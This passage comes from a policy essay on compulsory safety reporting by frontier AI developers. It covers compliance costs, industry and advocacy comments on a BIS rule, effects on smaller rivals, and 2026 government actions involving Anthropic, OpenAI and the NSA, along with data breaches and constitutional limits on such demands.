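BIS estimated in the Federal Register that its survey would take all the new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. It thought the rule would cover at most 15 companies, so each would spend at least 333 hours on average, or about two months of one employee's time. If only five companies had to report, the average would be 1,000 hours, or roughly half of a full-time job. This is a light burden for a company that trains frontier models, though not a negligible one.

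Business groups thought the estimate was too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked its members and concluded that BIS had understated the work. It said a single report would involve the people who manage the computers, build the models and test them, as well as lawyers and the business teams that forecast customers' demand for computing power. SIIA said quarterly reports would take considerably longer than BIS thought. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) said the figure "vastly underestimates" the time required.

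None of the three gave its own figure, and all represent companies that would prefer less paperwork. Still, their point about how many people would be involved is reasonable. If the true burden were ten times the bureau's estimate and each hour of work cost $200, each of 15 companies would spend about $670,000 a year, or 0.13% of the $500 million in revenue at which California's heavier duties begin. A large developer could easily afford this, but it might mind more if the work fell on the few people who run its safety tests.

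The trade groups mostly wanted BIS to ask less often. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted annual reports, while SIIA and CCIA would have accepted two a year. CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer questions instead of 30. These changes would have made reporting easier for companies but left BIS with older information. With annual reports, a company could have started and finished a training run before BIS learned of it.

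The government would have lost very little by granting other requests. CCIA wanted companies to be able to confirm that a model or computing cluster they had already reported was still in operation, without describing it again. BIS promised something similar in the notes it published with the draft, so the disagreement seems to have been about unclear wording. SIIA warned that too much data could make the information less valuable to BIS. Companies and officials both benefit from a shorter questionnaire, because companies can complete it more easily and officials have less to read.

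Winter and Bullock concede that other information-gathering rules have drawbacks too. Whistleblower laws might lead to a few more frivolous lawsuits from former employees. Overly broad protections could also make it easier for staff to leave with trade secrets.

### What companies say they want

The leading developers accepted the idea of compulsory reporting in 2024. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) summarised their comments on the BIS rule. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year, more time to answer questions, changes to some definitions and secure handling of what it sent. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure that safe, reliable and effective AI remained available.

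OpenAI's request suggests that the company was more worried about what the government might do with the reports than about the work of reporting. If BIS had agreed, OpenAI would have had less reason to fear that a frank answer would lead to stricter regulation. Its answers might then have been more honest, but the government could not have used the information in some of the ways that make it valuable to the public.

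Groups outside the leading companies were more divided. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule and urged Congress to authorise it explicitly. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, wanted BIS to withdraw it, arguing that it could stifle innovation and threaten companies' confidential information. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* agreed that collecting data would help the government understand the industry and its vulnerabilities, but criticised the criteria for deciding whom the rule would cover.

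Companies' positions on later laws have also varied. In 2025, OpenAI warned in a submission to the White House that "layers of laws and bureaucracy" could keep people from the benefits of advanced AI. Later that year, in August, it wrote to Governor Newsom, asking California to treat developers as complying with its rules if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, before Newsom signed it. By April 2026, according to Winter and Bullock, OpenAI was proposing a larger role for CAISI in testing models and setting standards. Anthropic had made similar suggestions, and some leading companies had asked for compulsory audits.

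Some investors have been more hostile. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group called Leading the Future. In November 2025, the group announced that it would campaign against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. An investor with stakes in dozens of start-ups may worry more than Anthropic does about rules that could later apply to small companies.

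A company's support for a law is only weak evidence that the law benefits it. Bullock noted in 2024 that the leading developers had already promised to share similar information voluntarily, so a compulsory rule would have added less work than it might seem. A company may also support a mild law to avoid a harsher one, or to stay on good terms with its regulator. These reasons would apply even if the reports did not improve government decisions.

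The evidence would be better if a government had restricted one model and not others because of what it had read, or if a company had avoided an accident because officials had passed on a warning. California's law and the AI Office's powers have not been in force long enough to provide much evidence of this kind. The best example so far is the METR researcher's discovery of weaknesses at Anthropic, which did not involve a government.

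### Large developers and smaller rivals

A report takes roughly as much work for a small company as for a large one, so it burdens the small company more. The $670,000 calculated above would be 13% of the revenue of a start-up that earned $5 million a year. Legislators try to avoid this by covering only the largest developers. BIS said that every company above its thresholds was a well-resourced technology company, and that small businesses could not usually get that much computing power.

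SIIA still feared that quarterly reports would burden start-ups. Ball explains how this could happen even with a high threshold. As the frontier advances, a fixed threshold that only the leading companies meet today will eventually cover smaller firms that may not be able to comply. BIS planned to update its thresholds, which would have helped. A threshold in a statute is harder to update because the legislature has to pass another law.

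The Center for Data Innovation argued that computing power is a poor measure of risk. A company with better methods may build a more dangerous model using fewer operations, and a threshold based on computing power would miss it. The center therefore wanted thresholds based on what models can do. Such thresholds would cover the right models more reliably, but they might be worse for small companies. Testing for dangerous abilities costs more than counting operations, and a small company with an unusually efficient model would have to report.

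The center also worried about open-source models, which volunteers in several countries may build together without clear ownership. It is hard to say who should report on such a model or who is responsible for its security. Mozilla (2024) argued in its comment on the same rule that open source helps smaller companies compete with large ones. Informal groups of volunteers are unlikely to train a model with 10^26 operations soon, so the rule would have had little immediate effect on them. If it had applied to them, BIS would have needed to name one responsible organisation for each project.

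Large developers might gain from reporting laws partly because their rivals lose. They already employ safety teams and publish system cards, so a law that requires such documents from everyone adds less work for them than for a competitor starting from nothing. Kolt and colleagues' principle of reciprocity could add to this advantage, because a small company that did not report would not receive warnings about dangers others had found. Kolt and colleagues suggest that every developer of frontier models could take part, but a start-up that builds products on someone else's model might need the warnings just as much.

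SB 53 seems to help smaller rivals more than it hurts them, because they can read the frameworks that the largest developers must publish and copy the useful parts for free. A start-up has more reason to worry about crossing the $500 million revenue threshold, where the law's heavier duties would suddenly apply, but by then it could afford to comply.

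## Whether governments would misuse the power or leak the information

A developer that can easily afford to write reports may still worry about how the government will use them. Bullock writes that, to libertarians, building up a government's capacity to regulate on a promise not to use it too early may look like handing over a hammer and promising that agencies "will not start hallucinating nails". Bullock admits that nobody can rule out abuse.

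The usual reply is that a government has less power to misuse if it can only ask developers for information than if it can also forbid models. A California official who reads an alarming summary under SB 53 cannot use that law to stop the model. Winter and Bullock add that legislators can limit how much authority they delegate, and that Congress and the White House can oversee the agencies. But they also want an agency to define which models the rules cover, because it can update the definition faster than a legislature can, and this would let the agency decide who has to report. The reply also doesn't apply to the FRONTIER Act, which would let one department both receive the reports and issue emergency orders.

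A bigger problem is that officials who receive reports may already have other powers. The federal government used several such powers on AI developers in 2026.

### The Department of War and Anthropic

The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) used Anthropic's Claude models under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services.

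Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day, a senior official at the department emailed Anthropic about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

That email appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court held in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's whole written case was a four-page memorandum, which warned that Claude might contain hidden "backdoors". The court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the department has installed it.

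A second court disagreed about a parallel designation under a different law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. In September, the judges held by two votes to one that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation, even if Anthropic's motives were good. They also found that the contract dispute, not the company's advocacy, had caused the ban. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked.

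On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

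No reporting law was involved. Anthropic volunteered its views on the limits of its models, in negotiations and in public, and the government responded with purchasing powers it already had. The case is good evidence for distrusting officials, but only weakly supports the claim that giving them more information makes them behave worse. The department already had information that should have reassured it, because it had spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting a security clearance and tested each new Claude model before using it.

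Two details should still worry supporters of reporting. The majority relied partly on what it called Anthropic's own admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), and a thorough safety framework contains many such admissions. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use, is also the law BIS relied on for its 2024 survey of developers, so the law that lets officials ask what a company has may also let them demand it.

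MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider. They argued that developers will hesitate to build safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a ban. If they are right, companies may also become less willing to describe their safeguards.

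### Restrictions on new models

A government order in June was a closer test of the objection. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and three days later the government ordered it to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. GovConWire reports that Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

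Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details, but somebody had apparently shown the government a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* traces the order to a finding by Amazon researchers. Anthropic reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order and concluded that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things without a jailbreak.

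This time information did lead quickly to intervention. But another company seems to have volunteered it, so again a reporting law was not responsible. The officials may also have misread the information. If every developer's safeguards have gaps like this, as Anthropic maintains, finding one is weak evidence that Fable was unusually dangerous. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, and the government may have known something it did not share. If officials had had comparable test results for every leading model, they could have compared Fable with the others before they acted.

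More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the order, saying it had taken the best models away from people defending computer systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government relented on 30 June. Anthropic then promised officials earlier access to its models and rapid notice of significant jailbreaks. The government therefore ended up with more information than before, but no statute limited how it could use that information.

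In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. By the end of June, both companies wanted a written procedure to replace case-by-case decisions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute made the process fair and transparent.

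This weakens the libertarian case for giving the government no new powers. The government had no proper process for regulating AI, but it still intervened, improvising with export controls and phone calls. The companies found this harder to deal with than a written rule.

### The cryptography request

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the government. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a somewhat narrower request, under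 which small teams could continue if they coordinated closely with the agency.

In their statement, the companies announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. But they restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret and added safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

The companies told the government about a danger and an agency then tried to limit their work, as the objection predicts. But the companies had volunteered the information, the agency made a request rather than an order, and the companies appear to have continued their work. The request also had an obvious security purpose, so on this evidence it would be hard to call the agency's action an abuse.

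The government also used the information well. On 2 December, American security agencies called for a faster move to newer encryption without the weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they intended.

The choice of agency is more troubling, because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones and might gain from knowing about a weakness before others do. Companies may also delay their next report if they expect it to bring a request to stop work. A legal deadline would help prevent such delays, and a law could send the report to an agency whose only job is defence.

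### Concentration of power

Confidential reporting could leave a few officials knowing far more about AI than the people supposed to supervise them. If those officials also control the armed forces or the police, they could use what they learn to choose which models to take over or which companies to punish.

The US government already handles some information about advanced models in secret. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) describes an executive order under which agencies assess the models' hacking abilities through a classified process, and the director of the NSA decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Members of Congress can't judge how officials use reports if they don't know what the reports contain, and Congress has had to learn some of this information from the companies. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland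 Security Committee on their new models, in what Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) describes as one of the first such briefings.

Officials can also misuse information by withholding it. In October 2024, about 40 researchers in an exercise run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems. The institute finished a report but never published it. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* cites people familiar with the matter who said officials wanted to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former employee said that publishing similar work had been very difficult under President Biden too.

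Transparency requirements reduce this danger, because officials can't suppress a document that anyone can download. For material too sensitive to publish, a law could give a congressional committee the same reports as the agency. The committee might leak them, but without them, oversight by elected officials would mean little.

Winter and Bullock's other safeguard, White House oversight, looks weaker now than when they wrote. The president personally ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, so closer White House oversight would not have protected the company.

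A reader who commented on Bullock's article thought a Supreme Court decision had made matters worse. According to the reader, the court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, which has long policed privacy and technology companies, at will. The reader expected this to make it harder to build an expert staff and test ideas for regulation.

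The ruling strengthens the objection less than it might seem, because the Commerce Department, which ran the 2024 survey and would receive reports under the FRONTIER Act, was never independent of the president. The ruling mainly prevents Congress from sending the reports instead to a commission whose members the president could not dismiss for reaching unwelcome conclusions. States still have some independence from the president. California's attorney general, for example, enforces SB 53 and answers to the state's voters. That is a reason to keep some reporting at state level, even if Winter and Bullock are right that federal agencies have more technical skill.

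### Leaks and break-ins

Well-meaning officials can also fail to keep information secret. In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the system through which companies file documents with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and stole earnings announcements before publication. The commission later alleged that traders had used them to make at least $4.1 million.

A break-in at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in January 2024 is a closer parallel to AI reporting. The agency held security plans and assessments of weaknesses that the law had required chemical plants to submit. It said it had found no evidence that the intruders had copied anything, but warned the plants that the intruders might have had access to these documents. An AI developer's account of how it protects its model weights would likewise be useful to a thief.

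Email has been a particular weakness. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told Congress that intruders had read staff emails containing highly sensitive information about banks' finances. Bloomberg reported that they had accessed about 150,000 emails, and that JPMorgan Chase and BNY then limited what they sent the regulator electronically. A breach can therefore leave a government with less information. This breach also supports SIIA's warning about the BIS rule.

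AI reports would expose less than the worst of these comparisons suggests. California asks for summaries, and neither its law nor New York's requires developers to hand over model weights. The most dangerous item in a government file would probably be a description of a developer's defences or of an unfixed weakness, such as the ones in cryptography.

The legal protections deal mainly with deliberate disclosure. Federal law exempts confidential business information from public-records requests, much as California law does for its reports. A federal employee who reveals a trade secret without permission can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. The EU AI Act goes a little further by requiring authorities to request only the data they strictly need and to protect it with adequate cybersecurity.

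None of these measures would stop a competent foreign intelligence service from stealing the information. Collecting less and deleting old reports would help. For the most sensitive details, officials could read the documents at the company's offices and take away only their own conclusions. That would leave less for anyone to steal from the government, though officials would also have less to consult later.

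### Legal limits on what governments can demand

American courts give agencies a lot of freedom to demand information. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission had told salt producers to file reports showing that they were obeying an earlier order. The Supreme Court upheld the demand and said an agency may investigate simply to check that nobody is breaking the law. But the inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too vague, and the information must be reasonably relevant.

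A request for a developer's test results would probably survive a Fourth Amendment challenge easily if a statute clearly authorised it. Critics of the BIS rule doubted that any statute clearly authorised the rule. A business must also generally have a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before being punished for refusing, as the Supreme Court held in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a case about hotel registers.

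The law protects trade secrets more after the government has them than before. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that a government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets that it had promised to keep confidential. A company had no such claim if it knew when it submitted its data that the government might disclose them. An explicit promise of secrecy in an AI reporting law would therefore give developers some protection, even if a later administration wanted to break it.

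The First Amendment, which protects free speech, is a less predictable limit because it also restricts the government's power to make people speak. Courts usually let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, but they are more suspicious of laws that demand opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably gone too far in making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In a separate case that year, the same court objected to a law that made online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful material, even though the assessments would have gone to state officials in confidence.

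xAI brought an early challenge to an AI disclosure law in December 2025. It sued over a California statute that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and argued that the law took its trade secrets and compelled it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law, but that was a preliminary decision and did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

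Under these precedents, incident reports and registrations look fairly safe from legal challenge, because they state facts such as the size of a training run or the time of a break-in. Risk assessments are more vulnerable, because a developer could argue that whether its model might cause a catastrophe is a matter of opinion on a controversial subject. California could reply that SB 53 concerns the safety of a product, while the social media laws concerned what people may say online. California's argument seems stronger, but a cautious legislature could instead require the test results and have its own experts judge the risk, though it would need to hire those experts first.
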